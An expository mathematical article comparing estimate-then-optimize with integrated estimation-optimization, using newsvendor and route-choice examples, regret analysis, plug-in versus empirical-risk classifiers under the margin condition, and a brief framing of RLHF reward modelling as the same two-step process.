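# When Integrated Estimation and Optimization Beats Estimating First and Optimizing Second

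## Two ways to get from data to a decision

Estimate-then-optimize and integrated estimation-optimization are two ways of using a statistical model to turn data into a decision. In estimate-then-optimize (ETO), an analyst fits the model to the data as closely as possible, then takes the decision that would be best if the fitted model were true. In integrated estimation-optimization (IEO), the analyst chooses the model's parameters by how well the resulting decisions would have performed on the data. The two methods can lead to different decisions even with the same data and model. The choice between them comes up wherever someone has to act on an uncertain forecast, for example in stocking a shop or investing in a portfolio. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists many other names for IEO, including task-based learning, decision-aware learning and end-to-end learning.

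Integrating estimation and optimization can help because a better forecast can produce a worse decision. In Liu's example, a driver chooses between two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a single number x, and the driver should switch routes when x passes a value near 1. A least-squares line through the past costs fits the data well overall, but it puts the switching point at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between the correct switching point and 4. Another line fits the data much less well but puts the switching point in the right place and gives nearly optimal choices.

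Examples like this favor IEO, but ETO is sometimes better. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) showed that, with enough data and a smooth cost, IEO does better than ETO if the model is wrong but worse if it is correct.

### The decision problem and three methods

A decision maker has to choose $w$ before a random quantity $z$ becomes known. The cost $c(w,z)$ is a known function, so once $z$ is in, anyone can work out what each choice would have cost. What the decision maker lacks is the probability distribution $P$ of $z$. With $P$ in hand, the best decision would be

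$$w^* = \arg\min_w v_0(w), \qquad v_0(w) = \mathbb{E}_P[c(w,z)].$$

Without it, there are only $n$ independent observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from $P$.

The plainest way to use them is to put the average over the data in place of the expectation. This is sample average approximation (SAA), and it needs no model at all:

$$\hat w^{\text{SAA}} = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(w, z_i).$$

ETO and IEO both bring in a model class, a family of distributions $P_\theta$ with one member for each value of a parameter $\theta$. Every member implies a decision, namely the one that would be best if that member were the true distribution:

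$$w_\theta = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[c(w,z)].$$

ETO picks $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which means taking the value under which the observed data are most probable (here $p_\theta$ is the density of $P_\theta$):

$$\hat\theta^{\text{ETO}} = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(z_i), \qquad \hat w^{\text{ETO}} = w_{\hat\theta^{\text{ETO}}}.$$

IEO picks the $\theta$ whose decision has the lowest average cost on the data:

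$$\hat\theta^{\text{IEO}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(w_\theta, z_i), \qquad \hat w^{\text{IEO}} = w_{\hat\theta^{\text{IEO}}}.$$

The first step of ETO does not use the cost function, so a shop whose costs change can keep its fitted $\theta$ and redo only the second step. Under IEO, the shop would have to fit the model again, because IEO uses the data only to evaluate the costs of decisions. SAA uses the data in the same way but has no model to limit the decisions it considers.

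IEO is usually the hardest of the three to compute. Scoring each trial value of $\theta$ requires solving an optimization problem. In one test, with several products sharing a limited capacity, Elmachtoub and colleagues tried every $\theta$ from 2 to 4 in steps of 0.01, which works for one parameter but not for a neural network. In linear problems such as route choice, a small change in the prediction also usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the cost has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Researchers therefore often train on a smoother substitute for the true cost, as Liu recounts.

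### The newsvendor problem

The standard small example in this field is the newsvendor problem. A vendor orders $w$ newspapers in the morning, before knowing the day's demand $z$. Suppose each unsold copy costs 1 and each copy short costs 9. Then

$$c(w,z) = \max\{w - z,\,0\} + 9\max\{z - w,\,0\}.$$

Each extra copy wastes 1 if it goes unsold and saves 9 if it sells. The vendor should therefore keep adding copies until the probability of a shortage falls to one in ten, which makes the best order the 90th percentile of demand. For other costs, the percentile is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs, a ratio that Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, call the critical quantile. Ordering the mean of demand would be a mistake, however well the vendor estimates it. But in problems where the cost is linear in the unknown quantity, as with travel times on a route,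 the decision maker needs only the mean.

For a model, let the vendor assume that demand is normal with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of 1, counting in hundreds of copies. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so

$$w_\theta = \theta + 1.28.$$

Now take ten days of demand, sorted from low to high: 8.6, 8.9, 9.2, 9.4, 9.7, 9.9, 10.2, 10.5, 11.6 and 12.0.

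Under ETO, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a normal mean is the sample average, which is 10.0. The order is 11.28.

Under SAA, the vendor chooses the order that would have had the lowest average cost over these ten days. That cost falls as the order rises to 11.6, stays flat from there to 12.0, and then climbs. The usual convention is to take the smallest of the tied orders, so the vendor orders 11.6, the ninth of the ten observations. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (Besbes and Mouchtaki, 2021) follows the same convention.

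Under IEO, the vendor chooses the $\theta$ for which ordering $\theta + 1.28$ costs the least on the data. With the same convention, that is $\theta = 10.32$, and the order is again 11.6. The value 10.32 is a worse estimate of mean demand than 10.0. It is the mean that puts the 90th percentile of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 at 11.6.

| Method | Fitted mean θ | Order | Average daily cost on the ten days |
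|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 10.00 | 11.28 | 2.32 |
| IEO | 10.32 | 11.60 | 2.00 |
| SAA | no model | 11.60 | 2.00 |

The three methods respond differently to small changes in the data. If demand on the busiest day had been 14.0 instead of 12.0, the average and the ETO order would both rise by 0.2, while the IEO and SAA orders would stay at 11.6. If the ninth observation had been 11.0 instead of 11.6, the IEO and SAA orders would drop by 0.6 and the ETO order by 0.06. ETO averages all ten days and relies on the normal shape to get from that average to the 90th percentile. IEO and SAA take the percentile directly from the data, where only one or two of the ten points lie near it.

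### How IEO differs from using no model

IEO and SAA minimize the same average cost, and in the table they agree. SAA searches over every possible decision, while IEO searches only over the decisions $w_\theta$ that are best under some member of the model class. With one newspaper and a free mean, this does not restrict IEO, because every order equals $\theta + 1.28$ for some $\theta$. More generally, Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that for smooth problems with a correct model, the two methods have the same regret in large samples if parameters and decisions correspond one to one near the true parameter.

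With two products, SAA and IEO can give different orders. Elmachtoub and colleagues ran tests in which product $j$ has mean demand $j\theta$, so one parameter governs all the products. Suppose the vendor also sells a second paper with the same costs, mean demand $2\theta$ and standard deviation 1. Over the same ten days, its demand averaged 20.0, and the two highest values were 21.0 and 21.4. SAA handles each paper separately and orders 11.6 and 21.0. No single value of $\theta$ gives both orders, because ordering 11.6 of the first paper requires $\theta = 10.32$, which makes the second order 21.92. IEO chooses $\theta = 10.06$, which gives the lowest total cost on the data, and orders 11.34 and 21.4. Raising $\theta$ slightly further would save money on the first paper but lose twice as much on the second, whose order rises twice as fast and already covers all ten days. ETO estimates $\theta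 = 10.0$ and orders 11.28 and 21.28.

On these ten days, the IEO orders cost 0.26 a day more than the SAA orders, but IEO uses the sales of both papers to set each order. Whether that justifies the extra cost depends on whether the second paper's mean demand really is twice the first's.

The restriction matters more when the decision can depend on circumstances. Suppose the vendor knows each morning's weather forecast $x$ and wants a rule that gives an order for every forecast. With no limit on the rule, SAA fails because it can choose "on a day with exactly this forecast, order exactly what sold that day", which has zero cost on the data but gives no guidance for a new forecast. The vendor has to restrict the rules, and a model is one way to do it. If mean demand is a linear function of $x$, then so is the order, and both ETO and IEO can fit it.

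### Regret and specification

The average cost on the data cannot decide between the methods. SAA minimizes that figure over all decisions and IEO over some of them, so SAA never does worse on it than IEO, and IEO never does worse than ETO. This holds for every data set, whatever the truth. The vendor cares about tomorrow's cost, which depends on the true distribution $P$. The usual measure is therefore regret, the true expected cost of a decision minus that of the best possible one:

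$$R(w) = v_0(w) - v_0(w^*).$$

Subtracting the second term removes the cost that nobody can avoid. If demand is normal with standard deviation 1, even a vendor who knows the distribution exactly pays 1.75 a day on average, because demand is random. Regret is the additional cost of not knowing the distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decision is optimal. Prediction error can be large even when the decision is nearly optimal, as it was for the driver with the poorly fitting line.

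For the newsvendor there is an explicit formula. If $F(z)$ is the probability that demand is at most $z$, the expression that Chen and Ma derive becomes, with the costs used here,

$$R(w) = 10\int_{w}^{w^*} \bigl(0.9 - F(z)\bigr)\,dz.$$

The integrand is zero at the best order and grows with distance from it, so a small miss causes little regret. For normal demand with standard deviation 1, missing the best order by a small amount $d$ causes regret of about $0.88\,d^2$, so halving the miss cuts the regret to about a quarter.

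Some authors divide regret by the best achievable cost to get relative regret. Besbes and Mouchtaki calculated SAA's exact expected relative regret under the least favourable distribution of demand. When the best order is the 90th percentile of demand, SAA needs 21 observations to guarantee an expected relative regret of 25%, 71 for 10% and 210 for 5%. They also found that the worst-case expected relative regret sometimes rises when the vendor collects one more observation.

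How well a model-based method performs depends on whether its model class contains the true distribution. A class is well-specified if some parameter value $\theta_0$ gives the distribution that generated the data, $P_{\theta_0} = P$. Otherwise it is misspecified. The vendor's class contains every normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If demand is actually normal with standard deviation 1.5, the class is misspecified, even though it has the right shape and can match the mean.

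Here is what the orders from the ten-day example would cost in regret under three possible truths.

| True demand | Does the class contain it? | Best order | Regret of 11.28 (ETO) | Regret of 11.60 (IEO, SAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 10, s.d. 1 | yes | 11.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Normal, mean 10.2, s.d. 1 | yes | 11.48 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Normal, mean 10, s.d. 1.5 | no | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

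The class is well-specified in the first two rows, yet the two orders switch places between them. One sample proves very little, because a different ten days would have produced different orders. The regret of a method is therefore random, and a fair comparison has to cover all the samples that could have occurred. One can compare average regret. One can also compare how likely each method is to exceed a given level of regret, as Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) do in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*.

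A misspecified class can still contain a model that leads to the best decision. In the third row, the best order is 11.92, and the vendor's class produces it at $\theta = 10.64$. That model has the wrong mean and the wrong spread, but the two errors cancel at the 90th percentile. With unlimited data, IEO would choose this $\theta$, while ETO would choose the true mean of 10 and still order 11.28. With the two linked newspapers, there might be no such $\theta$. IEO could then at best reach the best-in-class decision, which has the lowest true cost of any decision the class allows.

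Assuming that a model is exactly specified makes the theory simpler. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) call exact specification rare in reality and study the size of the specification error.

### Reward learning as the same two steps

Developers who train language models on human judgements also estimate first and optimize second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start from a model that they have already tuned on example answers, and people compare two of its answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. A reward model $r_\theta$ gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

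$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_2) - r_\theta(x,y_1)\bigr)}.$$

The developers fit $\theta$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Then they train the policy $\pi$, the rule by which the system produces answers, to score highly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the objective as the expected value of $r_\theta(x,y)$ minus a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one from the start of the process. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams in production rarely run this sequence just once, and keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. Each round still has the form of ETO, with the comparisons as data, the reward model as the fitted model and the policy as the decision. The match with the newsvendor is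 imperfect because the vendor knows the cost function and can use a day's demand to calculate what any order would have cost. A comparison shows only which of two answers somebody liked better, so it doesn't measure how well a policy would have done by writing a third.

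## Plug-in classifiers and direct error minimization under a margin condition

Classification is a decision problem with two choices. A spam filter, for example, uses a rule $f$ to predict a message's label $Y$ (1 for spam, 0 for ordinary mail) from $d$ numerical features $x$. The loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a message with features $x$ is spam, the best rule $f^*$ predicts 1 wherever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half.

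Where a rule disagrees with $f^*$, it loses $|2\eta(x)-1|$. At $\eta(x) = 0.6$, guessing 0 is wrong 60% of the time and guessing 1 is wrong 40% of the time, a difference of 0.2. Averaging this loss over all inputs gives the regret, which statisticians call the excess risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|2\eta(X)-1|\;\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq f^*(X)\}\bigr].$$

ETO here is a plug-in classifier. The designer estimates $\eta$ from $n$ labelled messages and guesses 1 wherever the estimate $\hat\eta$ is at least one half. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead chooses, from a fixed collection of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the $n$ messages. If the collection comes from a model, with one rule for each candidate $\eta$, then ERM is IEO. The designer can also specify the collection directly, for instance as all rules that guess 1 on a region with a smooth boundary, and ERM is then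 SAA restricted to that collection.

### Why plug-in rules looked slow

When a plug-in classifier disagrees with the best rule at $x$, the estimate and the true probability lie on opposite sides of one half. The estimation error at $x$ is then at least $|\eta(x)-1/2|$, so the loss is at most twice that error. Averaging over the inputs, whose distribution is $P_X$, gives the standard bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat f) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\int |\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)|\,P_X(dx).$$

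The right-hand side shrinks faster when $\eta$ is smoother. The smoothness $\beta$ is roughly the number of bounded derivatives $\eta$ has. More exactly, the Taylor polynomial of $\eta$ at any point must approximate $\eta$ to within a constant times the distance from that point raised to the power $\beta$. Good estimators then have an average error of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The ratio $\beta/(2\beta+d)$ is always below 1/2 and falls as $d$ rises. With $\beta = 2$, it is 1/3 for two features and 1/7 for ten, so halving the bound takes 8 times as much data with two features and 128 times as much with ten.

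ERM seemed to do much better than plug-in rules. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, studied how to tell which of two distributions produced a new observation. They estimated the region where the first density is higher directly, by minimizing errors on the data, without estimating either density. If that region is a convex part of the unit square and the densities cross at a nonzero slope, the regret falls at the rate $n^{-4/7}$. They concluded that direct procedures can outperform plug-in rules, which they called "always affected by slow nonparametric rates".

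Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, obtained similar results for classification. He measured the complexity of a collection of regions by a number $\rho$ such that the logarithm of the number of sets needed to approximate every region to within $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$. For regions whose boundary has smoothness $\gamma$, $\rho = (d-1)/\gamma$. If $\rho < 1$, ERM has regret of order $n^{-1/2}$ or better, and the exponent in this bound does not depend on $d$.

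### Smooth probabilities and simple boundaries

The plug-in and ERM rates apply to different problems, because the plug-in analysis assumes that $\eta$ is smooth, while the ERM analysis assumes that the boundary between the two decisions is simple. Neither property implies the other. Suppose the probability of spam jumps erratically between 0.6 and 0.9 on one side of a straight line, and between 0.1 and 0.4 on the other. Then $\eta$ is very hard to estimate, but the boundary is simple. Conversely, Tsybakov pointed out that one can construct a smooth $\eta$ with an irregular boundary by piecing together infinitely smooth functions on small cubes. A probability that varies smoothly and only slightly around one half can cross it in a very complicated pattern.

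In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007), Audibert and Tsybakov call the comparison "not quite legitimate" for this reason. They also cite Yang's 1999 result that the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is the best possible when smoothness of $\eta$ is the only assumption. That limit applies to every classifier, so ERM would be just as slow on those problems.

ERM also depends more on the number of features $d$ than it appears to, because the condition $\rho < 1$ requires $\gamma > d-1$. With ten features, the boundary must have smoothness above 9.

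### The margin condition

A wrong guess costs little where $\eta(x)$ is close to one half. Farther away it costs more, but there only a large estimation error can cause one. Much therefore depends on how many inputs lie close to one half. The margin condition, also called the low-noise condition, limits their number. For some constants $C_0 > 0$ and $\alpha \ge 0$,

$$P_X\bigl(0 < |\eta(X)-\tfrac12| \le t\bigr) \le C_0\,t^{\alpha} \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

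Exact ties do not count, because both guesses are then equally good. With $\alpha = 0$ the condition excludes nothing, and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties.

Suppose a single feature $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If $\eta(x) = x$, the inputs with a probability within $t$ of one half form an interval of length $2t$, so $\alpha = 1$. If $\eta(x) = \frac12 + 4(x-\frac12)^3$, the curve is almost flat where it crosses one half, and $\alpha = 1/3$. About 27% of inputs then have a probability within 0.01 of one half, compared with 2% for the straight line. If $\eta$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the midpoint, no input has a probability near one half, so the condition holds for every $\alpha$, which statisticians write as $\alpha = \infty$.

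Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a version of this condition for the difference between two densities. Tsybakov showed that ERM under it has regret of order

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha+\alpha\rho)}$$

when the boundary has complexity $\rho < 1$, and that no classifier can improve on this rate for regions with smooth boundaries. The rate approaches $1/n$ as $\alpha$ grows and $\rho$ shrinks. According to Audibert and Tsybakov, this work suggested two conjectures: that $1/n$ was the limit for any method, and that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than ERM. They disproved both.

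The margin condition also tightens the regret bound for plug-in classifiers. Suppose an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$ at every input. The plug-in classifier can then differ from the optimal classifier only where $\eta$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one half. Such inputs have probability at most $C_0\varepsilon^\alpha$, and choosing the wrong label at one of them adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the error probability there. The regret is therefore at most $2C_0\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$, whereas the standard bound is $2\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the estimation error cuts the new bound to a quarter, much as halving a small error did for the newsvendor.

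### The shell argument

A real estimator occasionally makes a large error somewhere, so the argument needs a way to deal with those. Audibert and Tsybakov require that large errors be exponentially unlikely at almost every input:

$$P\bigl(|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)| \ge \delta\bigr) \le C_1 \exp(-C_2\,a_n\,\delta^2) \quad\text{for all } \delta>0.$$

The quantity $a_n$ grows with $n$ and works like an effective number of observations near $x$, so the typical estimation error is about $a_n^{-1/2}$. Their general result (Theorem 3.1 in the preprint, Lemma 3.1 in the published paper) turns this tail bound into a regret bound.

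Let $\delta = a_n^{-1/2}$. We group the inputs by the distance between $\eta(x)$ and one half. The core contains inputs with distance between 0 and $\delta$, and shell $j$, for $j \ge 1$, contains those with distance between $2^{j-1}\delta$ and $2^j\delta$.

Suppose the classifier is wrong everywhere in the core. Each mistake adds at most $2\delta$ to the conditional excess risk, and by the margin condition the core has probability at most $C_0\delta^\alpha$. The core therefore contributes at most $2C_0\delta^{1+\alpha}$ to the excess risk.

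In shell $j$, a mistake loses at most $2^{j+1}\delta$. It can happen only if the estimation error is at least $2^{j-1}\delta$, which has probability at most $C_1\exp(-C_2 4^{j-1})$, since $a_n\delta^2 = 1$. By the margin condition, the shell itself has probability at most $C_0(2^j\delta)^\alpha$. Multiplying the three gives a contribution of at most

$$2C_0C_1\,\delta^{1+\alpha}\cdot 2^{j(1+\alpha)}\exp(-C_2 4^{j-1}).$$

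The factor $2^{j(1+\alpha)}$ grows because the outer shells can contain more inputs and mistakes there cost more. The exponential factor shrinks far faster. With $\alpha = 1$ and $C_2 = 1$, the part that depends on $j$ is 1.47 in the first shell, 0.29 in the second and 0.000007 in the third. The sum over all shells is therefore a finite constant times $\delta^{1+\alpha}$, the same order as the core, and

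$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat f) \le C\,a_n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}.$$

The exponential tail is essential to this rate. Audibert and Tsybakov also combined the margin condition with a bound on the mean squared error of $\hat\eta$, which controls large errors less tightly. With two features, $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, this approach gives regret of order $n^{-4/9}$, while the shell argument gives $n^{-2/3}$. Much of the apparent slowness of plug-in rules thus came from the method of proof. The shell argument also extends to linear optimization problems such as route choice.

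### How fast plug-in classifiers can be

To apply the result, Audibert and Tsybakov used local polynomial estimators, which estimate $\eta(x)$ by fitting a polynomial to the labels of nearby inputs. If "nearby" means within a distance of about $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, roughly $nh^d$ inputs qualify, and $a_n = n^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. This works if the density of the inputs stays between two positive constants wherever inputs occur, and if the region they occupy has no extremely thin spikes. No part of that region is then short of data. The regret of the plug-in classifier is at most of order

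$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The margin condition multiplies the old exponent by $1+\alpha$. Audibert and Tsybakov proved that when $\alpha\beta \le d$, no classifier can achieve a better rate over the whole class of such problems.

The rate is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ when $\alpha\beta > d/2$, and faster than $1/n$ when $(\alpha-1)\beta > d$. The preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, gives the second condition in this form. The published version has $\alpha\beta > d$, which does not follow from the exponent. For example, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $d = 1$ satisfy it, but the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, which is slower than $1/n$.

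Rates faster than $1/n$ are possible only in rather special problems. A very smooth $\eta$ moves away from one half gradually, so it tends to produce many near-ties, which a large $\alpha$ rules out. Audibert and Tsybakov proved that if $\alpha\min(1,\beta) > 1$, which every rate faster than $1/n$ requires, then $\eta$ cannot cross one half anywhere in the interior of the region where inputs occur. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a ball and $\eta(x) = \frac12 - C\|x\|^2$. The probability equals one half at the center and is lower everywhere else, so the optimal classifier ignores the features and always guesses 0. Here $\alpha = d/2$, and with four features and $\beta = 8$ the upper bound is of order $n^{-1.2}$.

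Learning is faster still when $\alpha = \infty$, which means that $\eta$ is always more than some fixed distance $t_0$ from one half, except where it equals one half exactly. A plug-in classifier can then make a worse prediction than the best classifier only if its estimate is off by more than $t_0$, and the regret falls exponentially in $n$. The exponential rate still requires $\eta$ to be at least slightly smooth. The earlier example with a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 does not qualify, because inputs occur right up to the jump. A band without inputs between the two regions would be enough, and Audibert and Tsybakov believed that something close to it is necessary. Without smoothness, $\alpha = \infty$ helps less. They cite a lower bound by Massart and Nédélec of order $(\log n)/n$ for problems in which the designer knows only that the best region belongs to a simple class.

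### The assumption matters more than the procedure

Audibert and Tsybakov concluded that the type of complexity assumption matters more than the choice between plug-in and ERM, although these results might suggest that estimating first is better. To support their conclusion, they built a hybrid procedure that lays a finite grid over the class of smooth functions $\eta$, turns each grid function into a rule by thresholding it at one half, and picks the rule with the fewest training errors. The procedure is a form of IEO because it selects the rule by its training errors.

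The hybrid has regret of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/((2+\alpha)\beta+d)}$$

with almost no restriction on the inputs, which can be very sparse in places. A matching lower bound shows that no classifier can do better under such weak conditions. The table compares the exponents, where a higher number means that regret falls faster. "Smoothness" refers to $\eta$ in the first three rate columns and to the boundary in the last.

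| α | Smoothness | Features | Plug-in, standard bound | Plug-in, margin condition, no sparse areas | Hybrid, margin condition, sparse areas allowed | ERM, margin condition, smooth boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In the first row, reducing the standard bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With the margin condition and no sparse areas, the same reduction takes about 32 times as much. Every method in the table converges more slowly with ten features, including ERM with a smooth boundary.

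The hybrid's lower exponents do not show that IEO is worse than ETO, because the hybrid's guarantee covers harder problems, where sparse areas are allowed. For these problems, the plug-in rate that Audibert and Tsybakov derived from mean squared error is slower than the hybrid's, with an exponent of 0.44 against 0.50 in the first row. But the plug-in rate is only an upper bound on that classifier's regret, so the comparison does not prove that the hybrid is better. The hybrid's guarantee shows that direct error minimization can be optimal when $\eta$ is smooth, but not that the two procedures perform equally well on every problem.

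The plug-in classifier is also easier to compute, because a local polynomial estimate requires only a small least-squares fit at each input. Finding the region with the fewest errors is much harder, and Tsybakov noted that for very large collections of regions, solutions were known in only a few cases, such as convex or monotone boundaries. Restricting the search to a finite grid makes the problem solvable in principle. However, the designer rarely knows $\alpha$ or the smoothness of $\eta$, and the hybrid's grid spacing depends on both, while the plug-in classifier's bandwidth depends on the smoothness but not on $\alpha$.

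Later work made it less important to know $\alpha$ and the complexity of the boundary in advance. Tsybakov had already shown how to choose among ERM classifiers without knowing either, though the resulting rate is slower by a logarithmic factor. Lecué (2007), in *Simultaneous Adaptation to the Margin and to Complexity in Classification*, combined classifiers with exponential weights, and the combination adapts to both. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) still analyzes classifiers through their boundaries, and uses Mammen and Tsybakov's approach to prove a limit on how fast classifiers can learn.

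The fast plug-in rates all require an estimate that converges to the true $\eta$. Assuming that $\eta$ is smooth is far weaker than assuming, say, that it is a logistic curve. If a designer fits a logistic curve when $\eta$ has another shape, the estimation error does not shrink to zero, so the tail condition fails. The shell argument then does not guarantee that the regret vanishes, however much data the designer collects.

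## Linear decision problems, where estimating first can converge faster

A driver crossing a city has to choose a route before knowing how long each street will take. The total time is the sum of the times on the streets driven, so it is linear in the decision. For such problems, *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares ETO and IEO using the same well-specified model class for both. When near-ties between routes are rare, the paper's regret bound for ETO falls much faster than its bound for IEO as the amount of data grows.

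### Only the mean matters

Let $Y$ be the list of travel times, one for each street, and let $w$ be a list with a 1 for each street on the route and a 0 for every other street. The trip then takes $Y^\top w$. Before choosing, the driver sees features $x$, such as the weather and recent traffic. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \in \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal W} \mathbb{E}[Y^\top w \mid X=x] = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal W} f^*(x)^\top w, \qquad f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x].$$

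The expected total is the sum of the expected times, so the driver needs only the mean time for each street, given the features. The driver doesn't need to know how widely the times vary or whether two streets tend to jam together.

Hu and colleagues call this contextual linear optimization, which also covers portfolios with uncertain returns and shipments with uncertain costs. The set $\mathcal W$ is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. For the driver, the corners are the individual routes. Classification is the case where $\mathcal W$ has two corners.

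A driver who has to arrive by a deadline needs to know more than the mean travel time, because a route with a lower mean may make the driver late more often. The mean can also be insufficient when the constraints are uncertain because, as Liu points out, a plan that fits the average capacity may be impossible to carry out on many days.

ETO fits a prediction function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$ by least squares, then picks the best route for the predicted times:

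$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|Y_i-f(X_i)\|^2, \qquad \pi_{\hat f}(x) = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\hat f(x)^\top w.$$

The IEO method is induced ERM. Every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ induces a policy $\pi_f$, and induced ERM selects the one that would have cost least on the data:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i^\top\pi_f(X_i).$$

Both methods require the time on every street on every past day, including streets that nobody in the data drove.

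### The same rate without a margin condition

Hu and colleagues used one number, $\nu$, to analyze both methods, whereas other work analyzed plug-in rules and ERM separately. This number describes how flexible the class $\mathcal F$ is, and for linear predictions it is at most the number of coefficients. They proved that $\nu$ also limits the flexibility of the induced policies, so it applies to induced ERM.

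If $\mathcal F$ contains $f^*$, both methods have regret of order $\sqrt{\nu/n}$ or better, up to logarithmic factors. For ETO, this follows from an analogue of the standard bound for plug-in classifiers.

No algorithm can improve on a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if the designer assumes only that the policy class contains the best policy. Hu and colleagues proved this limit using unusual problems in which the best decision beats the alternatives by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$ at every input. This gap shrinks as the data set grows, so the problem gets harder. In an actual city, the differences between routes don't shrink as a driver collects more data.

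### Near-ties between routes

For a fixed problem, the margin condition has the same form as in classification, with the difference $\Delta(x)$ between the expected times of the best and second-best routes in place of the distance from one half:

$$P\bigl(0<\Delta(X)\le t\bigr)\le C_0\,t^\alpha\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

Suppose a driver chooses between two routes each morning, and the difference between their expected times is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10 minutes. The routes are within $t$ minutes of each other on a fraction $t/10$ of mornings, so $\alpha=1$. If a forecast always overstates the first route's time by 2 minutes, the driver chooses wrongly on 10% of mornings and loses 1 minute on average on those mornings, so the regret is 0.1 minutes. Halving the forecast error halves both the frequency of wrong choices and the average time lost on each, which cuts the regret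 to 0.025 minutes.

The value $\alpha=1$ is typical. It holds, for example, when the features have a bounded density and $f^*$ is linear. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, worked out the exact regret from small prediction errors when the expected costs have a smooth distribution. For two routes, their formula reduces to

$$\text{regret}\approx\tfrac12\,p(0)\,\mathbb{E}[e^2\mid\text{the routes tie}],$$

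where $p(0)$ is the density of the difference in expected times at zero, and $e$ is the error in the predicted difference. In the example, $p(0)=1/20$ and $e=2$, which again gives 0.1. With more routes, there is a similar term for each pair of neighboring corners of the polytope. Errors that add the same amount to every route have no effect.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also checked the formula by simulation, using a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as decision sets. On a log-log plot of regret against prediction error, the slopes were between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2. If prediction error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, as it is for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, regret is therefore of order $1/n$.

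For general $\alpha$, Hu and colleagues proved that with a well-specified class the regret is at most of order

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}\ \text{ for ETO}, \qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}\ \text{ for induced ERM},$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows how much more data each bound requires for a tenfold reduction in regret.

| α | ETO exponent | Induced ERM exponent | Data for a tenfold reduction, ETO | Data for a tenfold reduction, induced ERM |
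|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 2.5 times | 16 times |

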